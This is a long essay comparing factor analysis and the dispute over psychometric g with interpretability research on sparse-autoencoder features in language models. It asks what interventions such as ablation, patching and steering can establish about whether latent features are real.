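# What interventions on a neural network can settle about whether its discovered features are real

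## Latent factors, the charge of reification, and what a network has inside

Factor analysis is a statistical method that describes many correlated measurements using a few variables that nobody measured directly. Psychologists developed it early in the twentieth century to study scores on mental tests. Critics have long complained that its users commit reification, which means treating a summary of correlations as a thing that exists and has effects. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now apply closely related methods to the numbers inside a trained network, and they call the parts they find features. The same complaint can be made against them. But unlike a psychologist with a table of test scores, they can also delete a feature from the running network, replace its value or increase it, and observe what happens to the output.

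### Factor analysis and the general factor

Suppose that a thousand pupils each sit several tests. The simplest factor model writes a pupil's score on test i as

xᵢ = λᵢ f + eᵢ

where f is the pupil's value on the latent factor, λᵢ is the loading of the test (how strongly it depends on the factor), and eᵢ is the error. Error here means everything the factor leaves out, so it includes skill peculiar to that one test as well as luck on the day. The factor value changes from pupil to pupil, while the loading belongs to the test. Analysts usually put all the scores on one scale first, so that loadings run from −1 to 1. If the errors have nothing to do with the factor or with each other, the correlation between any two tests has to equal the product of their loadings, and among pupils with the same f the tests should not correlate at all.

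The model can have more than one factor. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), a machine-learning paper that uses the method on its own results, gives the general form, in which each column of scores is approximately λᵢ₁f₁ + λᵢ₂f₂ + … + λᵢₖfₖ. The factors begin as abstract variables, and people interpret them afterwards by looking at which measurements load heavily on each factor.

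Factor analysis began in 1904 with the English psychologist Charles Spearman's study of children's performance in school subjects. Every pair of subjects correlated positively, and the correlations came close to the pattern a single factor would produce. For example, French and music correlated at 0.57, which is the product of their loadings on the factor, 0.88 and 0.65. Spearman called the factor g, for general intelligence, and held that each grade was the sum of g, an ability specific to the subject, and noise.

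That theory was testable, and it turned out to be false. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes how larger and more varied sets of tests left correlations that one factor could not explain. Psychologists responded by allowing several factors and keeping the name g for the leading one, or for a factor at the top of a hierarchy that explains the correlations among the lower ones. In that form g is much harder to refute. If every correlation in a table is positive, the Frobenius–Perron theorem about matrices guarantees one factor that describes more of the variance than any other and on which every test loads positively. Shalizi compares discovering such a factor to listing big square numbers and then noticing that none of them is prime.

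### Gould's charge and Carroll's reply

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known accusation of reification in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Gould objected to treating a mathematical axis as intelligence itself, a "thing" with a place in the brain, a degree of heritability and a single number for each person. Gould repeated the complaint in *Curveball* (1994), a magazine review of a later book on IQ, writing that the book assumed that g "captures a real property in the head" without defending the factor analysis behind that assumption.

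Gould's technical argument concerned rotation, a difficulty the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone had explained decades earlier in *The Vectors of Mind* (1934). Each trait can be represented as a point on the surface of a ball. Two traits that go together lie close to each other, two that exclude each other lie at opposite ends, and two unrelated ones lie ninety degrees apart, like the north pole and a point on the equator. The correlations determine where the points lie relative to one another, but describing a point by coordinates requires axes, and the correlations do not determine where the axes go. The factors are the axes, so the data can show how many factors an analyst needs but not which ones they are. Thurstone thought it as pointless to ask whether there "really" are several factors, when one would do, as to ask how many accelerations "really" move a particle.

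Suppose a verbal test and a spatial test, both free of error, correlate at 0.5. One analyst runs the first axis midway between them. Both tests then load 0.87 on it, which looks like general ability, and they load +0.5 and −0.5 on a second axis that contrasts words with shapes. Another analyst rotates these axes by 45 degrees. Now the verbal test loads 0.97 on one factor and 0.26 on the other, and the spatial test does the reverse, which looks like two separate abilities with a little overlap. In either description, multiplying the two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation of 0.5, apart from rounding. Gould described this by saying that g disappears under rotation, and concluded from it that g "cannot have inherent reality".

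John B. Carroll, a psychologist who spent much of a career on factor analysis, answered the charge of reification in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* (1995). Carroll agreed that factors are not physical things and denied that competent analysts think they are. Carroll considered them at most sources of variance, which help explain observations as mass and force do in physics. Carroll compared choosing a rotation to choosing two numbers that multiply to 48. Infinitely many pairs do, and the product alone does not favour 3 and 16. Analysts, however, have a further criterion for choosing a rotation, which Thurstone called simple structure. They place the axes so that loadings are as far as possible either zero or positive and each test depends on few factors. Carroll held that this criterion adds information. When the resulting axes correlate, a higher-order factor such as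 g can account for the correlation, and Carroll estimated that such a factor typically makes up about half of the variance that a cognitive test shares with others.

The two agreed on more than their tone suggests. Neither thought that a factor is an object or that a correlation reveals its own cause. Carroll wrote that the causal standing of a factor is "only a hypothesis to be later confirmed or disconfirmed". They disagreed about whether one placement of the axes is better justified than the others, and simple structure helps to settle this only to the extent that its assumption is true. If the mind works through abilities that each affect a few tests, the criterion will tend to find them, but it will return a tidy answer even if the mind doesn't work that way. Carroll also cautioned that a g drawn from mostly verbal tests will lean towards verbal ability. This dependence on the choice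 of tests would be odd for a thing in the head, but not for a summary of the tests.

### What correlations leave undecided

Defenders of g often point to how much of the variance in test scores it "explains". To test how impressive that should be, Shalizi drew the correlations among five imaginary tests at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, rejecting any set that could not form a valid correlation matrix. He then generated scores for a thousand imaginary people. He had included no common cause, but standard software still found a single factor that described 0.559 of the variance, with loadings from 0.279 to 0.998. Over a thousand repeats with new random correlations, the average was 0.471. On real intelligence tests, by Shalizi's account, g usually describes between a quarter and two-thirds of the variance, and typically about a third.

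The simulation then dropped the second test, which fitted the factor badly, and the factor's share of the variance rose to 0.679. Questionnaire designers often drop items for the same reason, and one who keeps doing so will end up with a strong main factor, whatever the items measure.

Shalizi notes in a footnote that the random table in this first simulation badly fails a proper test of the one-factor model. The loadings of the first and fifth tests imply a correlation of 0.52, but the actual correlation was 0.24. The simulation therefore refutes the argument from variance explained, but it does not refute the argument from good fit, which says we should believe in a single factor when the whole pattern of correlations matches what one factor predicts.

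Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman, had an answer to that by 1914. In Thomson's model the mind contains a great many small, independent abilities, and each test calls on a random selection of them. Tests correlate because their selections overlap. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the algebra for the simplest case. Let there be N abilities of equal importance, and let test i use a fraction pᵢ of them. Two tests will share about pᵢpⱼN abilities, and the expected correlation between them is

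pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ

which is a product of one number for each test. A single factor with loadings √pᵢ and √pⱼ implies exactly the same thing.

Shalizi ran a version of this with eleven tests, the number in one widely used adult IQ battery. Each test drew up to 500 abilities from a common pool of 500 and had up to 500 more of its own, which made 2,766 abilities in all, each independent of the others. Only three of them entered into all eleven tests. Factor analysis of a thousand simulated people still gave a plausible g, a single factor that described 0.478 of the variance, although the simulation included no general ability. This time the one-factor model passed the fit test (p = 0.709). The loadings can be predicted by hand. The first test used 506 abilities, 478 of them from the pool, so its expected loading is 478/√(500 × 506), or about 0.95, and the estimated loading was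 0.955. Over a thousand repeats the factor described 0.290 of the variance on average, so the first run's share was higher than usual.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, concluded that no statistical test can tell Thomson's model from Spearman's. A later comparison, *Measuring mental capacity*, adds that the two models give radically different accounts of how the brain works. In a notebook page, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests, as an idea for someone to work out, that something other than correlations might separate them. A model with few factors confines people's expected scores to a flat, low-dimensional slice of the space of possible scores, while Thomson's model with many abilities apparently does not.

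The fullest answer to Shalizi is a long blog post, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*. It accepts the theorem about positive correlations but disputes Shalizi's claim that tests correlate because people design them to. The post lists batteries that produced g even though their designers ignored or rejected it. The 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery was designed to measure nine broad abilities, yet all of its 29 subtests correlate positively. When researchers gave 42 tests from three different batteries to one group of twins and their relatives, all 861 correlations were positive, and the g factors of the three batteries were statistically indistinguishable. These results are good evidence that the positive correlations reflect something about people, and Shalizi's claim about design looks wrong. They are weaker evidence for a single cause, because Thomson's model also produces batteries whose leading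 factors agree if every battery draws widely on the same pool of small abilities.

The post does better when it leaves correlations behind. It quotes an objection by the psychologist Arthur Jensen. If two abilities correlate because they share elements, then damage that wipes out one should harm the other, but some people have lost one ability almost entirely, through brain injury for example, and kept others that normally correlate with it. The picture offered in place of shared elements is of two motors running off one battery. They slow down together as the battery drains, and breaking one does nothing to the other. Whatever the merits of the cases, the argument has a different form from everything before it, because it asks what happens to one part when something breaks another. (Psychologists have a few further ways of acting on a supposed latent variable, and these can sometimes settle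 what correlations leave open.)

The post also argues that g would still exist if Thomson's model were true, just as people still differ in height even though height is the sum of many bones. This is a fair point about description, and Shalizi could accept most of it, since he never denied that g can be defined or that it summarises the correlations. But it defends g as a summary rather than as a cause. Height can be measured and used in prediction, but it is not one of the things that make bones grow. Tredoux also asks why anyone should prefer to reify a "gaggle of little gs" over one big one. Thomson's abilities are indeed no more visible than Spearman's factor, but the argument only requires that they be possible. As long as they could have produced the table of correlations, the table is not evidence against them.

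### Activations, directions and features

Factor analysis also works on AI systems when they are treated as test-takers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance. This kind of analysis compares whole models from the outside, whereas research on features examines the inside of one model.

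A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old. It uses the last list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers used as multipliers. The activations are the intermediate results, which change with every input. Anyone who has the model can record all the activations exactly.

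The numbers are hard to interpret one neuron, or list entry, at a time. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains that many neurons respond in several unrelated contexts. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron. The activation along a direction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, with fixed weights. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for far more than several thousand directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so features interfere very little if only a few are present at a time.

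Researchers look for such directions by feeding the model many unlabelled texts, collecting the activations at some layer, and applying a method for finding a simpler description of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this procedure and acknowledges that it relies on the hope that structure in the activations matches the structure of the computation. The earlier methods included principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders.

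A sparse autoencoder is itself a small network, with two halves. The encoder takes an activation list x and computes a much longer list of feature values z₁, z₂, … zₘ. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and the whole set is its dictionary. Training adjusts both halves of the autoencoder to reduce both the squared difference between x and its reconstruction and the total size of the feature values. The penalty on total size drives most of the values to zero, so the dictionary may have many thousands of entries while any one activation uses only a handful. Someone then reads the texts on which an entry is most active and labels the entry according to what those texts have in common.

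The equation is nearly the same as the factor model's, with feature values in place of the factors and the numbers in each direction in place of the loadings. Both methods are used to find a compact description of a large table of correlated numbers, and in both cases people interpret the result afterwards. Using a computer does not make that interpretation easier. Thurstone reported a factor in students' attitudes to divorce, communism, evolution and the church, and could not decide whether to call it radicalism or religion.

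The rotation problem also applies to autoencoders. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that a rotated factor model fits the data equally well, and that the only way to rule out rotations is to add an assumption they would violate. Carroll assumed simple structure, while autoencoders rely on sparsity. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows for a simple linear case that, without sparsity, a rotated decoder reconstructs every input identically from different features. Sparsity helps a good deal, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method that aims only at reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that a learned feature for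 "Einstein" split further into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The dictionary alone does not show which of these features the network uses, if any.

The comparison also has limits, and some of them favour the network. Factor analysis of test scores usually works from differences between people, and a structure found across people need not govern what happens within any one of them. *Beyond Structure and Change*, a study of intellectual development, found that g is a robust description of the abilities children have attained, but not by itself the factor that organises change within a child. A sparse autoencoder instead works from differences between inputs to the same network. A feature's value can also be calculated exactly, because the activations it depends on are all recorded. In Spearman's original model, nobody could calculate a person's g even from perfect tests, since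 k tests give k equations with k + 1 unknowns, which are g and one specific ability for each test.

Features could still be reifications, however, because researchers want to claim more about them than that they can be computed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) first defines a feature as an aspect of the model's internals that corresponds to a condition in the outside world and that the model uses in carrying out its task. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations from a few directions at a time, with no reward for correspondence or use, so it could learn a direction that helps reconstruction but that the later layers don't use. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns against confusing information that can be read out of the activations with information that the model's behaviour depends on. Someone who claims, from the dictionary alone, that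 a model mentioned relativity because its Einstein feature was active is reifying the feature, as Gould accused Spearman of reifying *g*.

But researchers can intervene on a network's features. The word "feature" can mean a single neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry or part of a circuit, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that all of these are internal units open to intervention. There are three main ways to intervene. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, while the rest of the network keeps running. Activation patching runs the network on one input but replaces a component's value with the one it has on another input. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it, to push the output one way.

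Removing, replacing or amplifying a feature takes a few lines of code, and a researcher can repeat the intervention on thousands of inputs and undo it afterwards. Carroll left whether a factor was a cause as a hypothesis for others to test, but the person who finds a feature in a network can test it the same afternoon. Still, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists recovering the right direction and the effect of intervening on it as separate claims that each need their own evidence. Do these interventions answer the whole charge of reification, or only the part about causes?

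## What it can mean to call a discovered component real

Whether an intervention answers the charge of reification depends on what "real" means here. People use the word for several claims at once, and each needs different evidence. For example, a network can contain information it never uses, or use a direction that fits no human concept.

Suppose a researcher gives a language model film reviews that all end with the unfinished sentence "Overall, the film was". The model gives a high probability to "great" after favourable reviews and to "terrible" after unfavourable ones. The researcher records the activations at layer 12 and finds that the two kinds of review produce activations in different regions. The researcher then takes the direction from one group's average to the other's, calls it the sentiment direction, and says it is real. That claim could mean any of the following.

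1. The information is present. Someone who saw only the activations could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The evidence is a probe, a small classifier that the researcher trains on some of the activations and tests on the rest.
2. The network uses the information. Later layers produce a different output because of where the activation lies along the direction. To check, the researcher has to move the activation along it and see whether "great" loses ground to "terrible".
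3. The direction plays a stated role, such as carrying the reviewer's overall verdict forward to the last word. The evidence is a set of predictions that follow from this role and not from other roles it might have.
4. It is the only correct unit, so no other direction or set of directions describes the computation equally well. That takes a search for rivals, or a proof that there can't be any.
5. It matches the human concept of sentiment, as opposed to politeness or enthusiasm. The researcher needs texts that separate these, such as courteous bad reviews and rude good ones.
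6. It matches something in the world, for example how much the reviewers enjoyed the film. Only evidence about the reviewers can show that.

Evidence that a component is real in one of these senses may have no bearing on the others. In the dispute over g, Gould used rotation to argue against uniqueness, while Carroll's caution about causes concerned use.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

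*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims like these using three kinds of question distinguished by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association questions are about whether two things go together when nobody interferes. Intervention questions are about what happens when someone sets one of them from outside. Counterfactual questions are about how a single case that has already occurred would have turned out if one thing had been different. Evidence that answers one kind of question doesn't in general answer the next kind.

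An association question compares p(y | h), the probability of an output y given the activation h that happened to occur, with p(y), its overall probability. An intervention question concerns p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of y when the researcher sets the activation to h′. The two questions can have different answers. If the opening sentence of a review affects both the activation along the sentiment direction and, by a separate route, the last word, that activation will predict the last word very well, but setting it to another value will not change the word.

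Joshi and colleagues imagine a probe that reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. They say this would show that sentiment is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents sentiment there. They also want researchers to name an estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if it could be computed exactly. The question "What does this direction do?" has no estimand until it is narrowed to something like "How far does the probability of 'great' fall, on average over these 500 reviews, when I set the direction to its average value?"

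Even a well-chosen quantity may be consistent with several explanations. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available observations and interventions. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The two are equivalent to someone who can only look at them and weigh them, but a magnet distinguishes them. Similarly, if every favourable review in the data is also long, "sentiment direction" and "length direction" belong to the same class until someone adds short favourable reviews. How much this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require identifying related directions as a group, whereas changing a single item of a model's knowledge requires identifying the individual element.

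They also tried to measure how often published claims go beyond their evidence, using 186 claims from 50 papers. In 99 of the claims (53%), the wording could suggest a stronger kind of conclusion than the method supports. I would not rely heavily on that number, because language models coded the claims and took the wording at face value. A paper that used the phrase "the circuit" could count as claiming uniqueness even if it later acknowledged that there might be other circuits. Seven models agreed only moderately on the size of the gap (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the share falls to 47% if customary phrases are excused.

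### The same input, run twice

Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. They follow Pearl's three steps for evaluating a counterfactual, which are to infer the hidden circumstances of a particular case from what actually happened, change the variable of interest, and work out what would have followed with those circumstances held fixed. A doctor cannot directly work out whether a patient would have recovered without a drug, because the circumstances are mostly unknown and nobody can treat the same patient twice. Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching performs only the second step and lacks the structural model that the other two require.

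For a trained network that seems too strong. The input and the weights fix every activation, apart from small rounding differences, and the researcher has both. The structural model is the network's own arithmetic. To find out what the model would have computed for this very review if the sentiment direction had stood at −3 instead of +3, the researcher runs the review again and sets it to −3. If the probability of "great" goes from 0.8 to 0.3, that is the answer, and there are no hidden circumstances left to infer. (Where a program picks the next word at random, the researcher can compare the probabilities or reuse the same random numbers.)

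The same goes for an example from Joshi and colleagues. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have produced if layer 5 had held the values it has when the model reads "The Colosseum is in". Rerunning the model with those values answers the question. But they leave for further research the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

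However, a rerun shows the effect of editing an activation, which need not be the effect of changing the concept. Imagine a layer with only two numbers, where sentiment lies along (1, 0) and formality along (0.6, 0.8). A review that scores 1 on both produces the activation

1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

The researcher wants to remove the sentiment and so sets the first number to zero, which leaves (0, 0.8). A formal review with a sentiment of −0.6 would produce the same activation, so the rerun shows precisely what happens when the review is made mildly unfavourable rather than neutral.

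A claim such as "the model would have written 'terrible' if it had classed the review as negative" is a counterfactual about a concept, sentiment. To test it, the researcher needs to know which edit to the network changes sentiment and nothing else, and rerunning the network with an edit doesn't show this. The researcher could rewrite the review instead, but the new review would differ in other ways too. The caution of Joshi and colleagues is therefore justified for counterfactuals about concepts.

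### Making a difference and playing a role

Even an edit that changes the right thing may not reveal what the direction is for. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance (whether changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component does). In their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the singing recovers after a while. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect is a poor guide to the region's own function.

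To establish a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it supposedly performs and deriving predictions that would fail if it did something else. The sentiment direction might represent the reviewer's verdict, keep a running tally of pleasant and unpleasant words, or merely favour certain adjectives at the end of a sentence. Under all three accounts, lowering activation along this direction will make "terrible" more likely after "Overall, the film was". But if a review calls the film "not bad at all", a tally of words should come out negative, while a verdict should not. And if the unfinished sentence becomes "The reviewer gave it a score of", lowering the activation should lower the score if the direction represents the verdict, but not if it only favours certain adjectives.

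This distinction is one of the paper's five principles. The paper also gives a preliminary principle, that every inference depends on how the researcher took the measurement. Activation patching, for example, can give different results if the researcher corrupts the input or measures the output differently. Another principle is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode information about a task from the remaining neurons as a population after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it. Someone who had studied only selective neurons would have missed this, and someone who looks only for single directions could make a similar mistake.

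Hu and colleagues also distinguish information that is represented from information that is used. Another of their principles is to examine how roles fit together, which they illustrate with mice preparing a movement. Silencing a motor area in one hemisphere displaced the preparatory activity there, but the activity soon returned to its pattern. Silencing the area in both hemispheres prevented that recovery. This difference indicated two partly redundant modules, either of which could restore the other. Experiments on one hemisphere alone would not have shown this. The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and separately trained networks, and to change the unit of analysis if something other than the original component proves stable.

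Hu and colleagues are equally strict about drawing conclusions about the world from a model. If a model trained on reviews has one sentiment direction, that suggests reviewers' opinions might vary along one scale. But the direction may be a convenient way to predict text that has little to do with how the opinions arose. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism in a model as a source of precise hypotheses, which need testing with new data or experiments on people rather than more interventions on the model.

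### Representation and the possibility of error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for representation and a test for each. A set of activations represents a property if it bears information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

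The test for information is a probe. If Z is the sentiment of a review and h the activation, the information that one carries about the other is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the sentiment beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. When half of the reviews are favourable, the first term is 1 bit. A probe's expected error, measured in bits, can never be smaller than the second term. So a probe with an expected error of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about sentiment.

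To test whether the network uses sentiment, the researcher applies an edit that makes probes less certain about it but leaves their predictions about other properties roughly unchanged. Nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so Harding wants the edit to work against every probe that could plausibly stand in for them. The output must then get worse "in an expected way". If the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" move from 90% and 10% to about even, the network was probably using sentiment. If the model instead starts producing ungrammatical endings, the edit has damaged something else.

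Keeping the other properties fixed is difficult. Harding accepts that no one can train a probe for every property, and suggests comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. When two properties always occur together in the training data, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

Harding's third criterion matters because a representation can be false, while on one influential view merely carrying information leaves no room for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Suppose a sarcastic review reads "A triumph. I only fell asleep twice", and the model continues with "great". The researcher then moves the activation towards the value typical of unfavourable reviews, keeping other properties steady. If the model now continues with "terrible",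 the mistake lay at least partly in what the activation conveyed about sentiment.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when a model's internal states count as beliefs, finds this criterion redundant for that purpose. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops it, and objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. That objection has some force, because a direction that represents sentiment when the model completes reviews might not count as representing it when the model translates them. But the correction test is worth running however one defines representation, because a direction that accounts for a model's errors as well as its successes is less likely to be a by-product.

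Harding's framework covers properties of the input, relative to a task. Harding deliberately leaves aside how a model's states could refer to the world. Like the others so far, the framework does not address whether a sentiment direction exists in its own right.

### "If you can spray them"

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that intervention can settle whether something exists. *Manipulative success and the unreal* (Gelfert, 2003) recounts the experiment behind his argument. Physicists at Stanford were looking for electric charges smaller than an electron's by watching how a superconducting metal ball moved in a field. To adjust the ball's charge, they sprayed it with electrons or positrons, the electron's positively charged counterpart. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real".

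The argument is based on using a thing as a tool. The Stanford physicists relied on what electrons do to investigate something else, and were not testing whether electrons exist. Hacking thought explanation a poor reason for believing in unseen things, because a theory can explain the evidence and still be false. It is much harder to see how people could keep designing working instruments around the causal powers of electrons if there were no electrons. Hacking never quite spelled this out, and *What is Hacking's argument for entity realism?* (2016) distinguishes five readings, one of which is that it isn't an argument at all. The most persuasive reading is probably that the instruments' success would be a miracle if electrons didn't exist.

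Researchers can use features in this way. After finding the sentiment direction, they might raise it by a fixed amount to learn which later components respond to sentiment, or whether the model's plot summaries depend on it. Steering experiments have found many directions with predictable effects. By Hacking's standard, such a direction would seem as real as an electron.

Gelfert objects that the standard counts too many things as real. While developing the transistor in 1947, John Bardeen and William Brattain found that their device amplified a current only when the polarity was the opposite of what they had planned. It behaved as though positive particles were entering the material, but the only particles that move freely through a semiconductor are electrons, which are negative. Bardeen and Brattain had injected "holes", places where an electron is missing, which travel through the material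 much as bubbles travel through water. Physicists call holes and similar phenomena quasi-particles. Physicists can inject quasi-particles, steer them and build devices out of them, yet Gelfert holds that nothing is there except electrons and atoms behaving collectively.

The magnon, another quasi-particle, is more like a feature. In a magnet whose N electrons all have aligned spins, flipping one spin reduces the magnetisation by one unit. A wave in which every spin tilts slightly, each contributing 1/N of a unit, has the same total effect, and physicists treat the wave as one particle. A direction in a network is also spread over many numbers, and moving along it may change each one only a little.

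Gelfert's deeper objection is that quasi-particles lack definite identity conditions. No particular set of electrons makes up a given magnon, and the same electrons can support other quasi-particles at the same time. Gelfert compares this to the name "Jack the Ripper", which would refer to nobody if a different person had committed each murder, even though the murders were real. Similarly, a researcher who intervenes on the sentiment direction may be changing several small things that favourable reviews have in common. Anyone who accepts Hacking's standard must therefore either accept many new entities as real or use theory to rule them out, and Hacking had hoped to do without theory. *Making the unreal real* (2025) argues that phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped during burning, would also have met the standard.

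A realist can reply that a collective effect can still be real. *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010), a physicist's blog post, quotes the philosopher Brigitte Falkenburg's comparison with a share price. The price results from the behaviour of all the investors. Speculators can push it up or down, and its fall can wreck an economy. It would be odd to conclude that share prices, like the winged horse Pegasus, don't exist. A commenter who says they wrote Gelfert's paper replies that the example supports the other side, since a share price is nothing more than what people will pay. The commenter adds that quasi-particles are obviously "real enough" in the sense that they can be manipulated, but that the paper's main point was that manipulation alone cannot settle whether they are real.

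By this stage the two sides hardly disagree about the facts, since both accept that holes are collective effects and that engineers can exploit them. The comparison with share prices seems right for features, but it doesn't distinguish them from arbitrary directions, because a network's activations have a value along every direction. Pushing the activations hard enough along even a random direction will usually change the output. Hacking's argument has force only in its more demanding form, where people use a thing to produce "well-understood effects" in something else. To understand the effects of moving the sentiment direction, they need to know its role.

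### Causes without a verdict on existence

James Woodward's account of causation does not rely on Hacking's conclusion. In *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry*, he summarises it as the claim that C causes E if the right kind of manipulation of C would change E. A manipulation is of the right kind when any change in E comes about only through C. C can be a particle, a price or a pattern, as long as it can vary and someone could, at least in principle, change it.

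The account also allows finer causal claims than "it matters". Let X be the sentiment direction, Y a component in a later layer, and Z the model's preference for "great", and suppose that

Y = cX
Z = aX + bY

The total effect of X on Z is a + bc, where a is the direct effect and bc is the effect through Y. With a = 0.5, b = 2 and c = 0.4, raising the direction by one unit raises the preference by 1.3. If the researcher holds Y fixed, the increase is only 0.5. If b is −1.25 instead, the direct and indirect effects cancel and the total effect is zero, even though the network uses the direction in both routes. So when intervening on a component doesn't change the output, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the component.

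Woodward treats the stability of a relationship as separate from whether it is causal. A relationship can be causal in the circumstances of one experiment and fail elsewhere, and how widely it holds varies by degree. If lowering the sentiment direction changes the endings of film reviews but not of restaurant reviews, the direction is still a cause in film reviews, but it is a poor candidate for the model's general way of handling sentiment.

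Joshi and colleagues are similarly reserved about what exists. They treat identifiability as a question of which structure the evidence can recover, and they compare different sets of latent variables to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry with different numbers. On that view, it would be a mistake to ask which set of axes exists, though we could still ask what stays the same under all of them.

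Woodward's account separates the two parts of the charge of reification: that a direction is not a thing, and that it has no effects. If a clean intervention on the sentiment direction changes the model's output, the direction has effects, so the second part of the charge fails even if the first is never settled.

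## What interventions have settled about latent factors in people

Nobody can set a person's depression or general ability to a chosen value, as a researcher can set an activation, but psychologists can study events that may change a hidden cause of people's test scores. These include drugs, therapy, extra years of compulsory schooling, and strokes or bullet wounds that destroy particular parts of the brain. How the scores change afterwards can rule out explanations that fitted the original correlations well.

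### One hidden cause and two symptoms

The philosophers Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, work through a very small example. Some people are depressed and the rest are not, and depression makes both fear and loathing more likely. A researcher can find out who has each symptom but not who is depressed. The model has five unknown numbers: the share of people who are depressed, d; the rate of fear among the depressed, a₁, and among everyone else, a₀; and the corresponding rates of loathing, b₁ and b₀. Depression is the only reason the symptoms go together, so they are independent within each group, and

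P(fear) = d a₁ + (1 − d) a₀

P(loathing) = d b₁ + (1 − d) b₀

P(both) = d a₁b₁ + (1 − d) a₀b₀

A survey of these two symptoms provides only these three numbers, because the share of people with any other combination follows from them. Three equations don't determine five unknowns, so infinitely many versions of the model fit equally well, and surveying more people doesn't narrow them down.

In one of those versions, model A, 40% of people are depressed. The rate of fear is 0.8 among the depressed and 0.2 among the rest, and the rates of loathing are 0.7 and 0.1 respectively. In another, model B, 50% are depressed, and the corresponding rates are 0.74 and 0.14 for fear and 0.628 and 0.052 for loathing. Both models imply that 44% of people have fear, 34% have loathing and 23.6% have both. But they differ in how common depression is and how strongly it affects each symptom, which are the main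 things we would want to know about it.

Suppose that everyone then receives a treatment that makes depression less common but does not change how often each symptom occurs among depressed people or among others. Surveying them again adds three observed numbers and only one unknown, the new share of depressed people, so there are now six equations for six unknowns. Equal counts don't guarantee a single solution, but Romeijn and Williamson prove that any solution is unique except that the two values of the latent variable can swap places, so that "depressed" becomes "not depressed" throughout. A researcher who assumes that the treatment helps can rule out the swapped solution.

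If model A is true and the treatment lowers the share of depressed people from 0.4 to 0.2, fear falls to 0.32. Model B can match that figure only if its share of depressed people falls to 0.3, but then its other two predictions are wrong.

| | Observed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, before | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Loathing, before | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both, before | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
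| Fear, after | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Loathing, after | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.2248 |
| Both, after | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.1445 |

The reason is easiest to see in the changes. In model A, depression adds 0.6 to a person's chance of both fear and loathing, so the two symptoms should become rarer by the same amount, and each does fall by 0.12. In model B, depression adds 0.6 to the chance of fear but only 0.576 to the chance of loathing, so loathing should fall 96% as far as fear. These predictions hold however strong the treatment is, so the researcher doesn't have to know how many people it cured.

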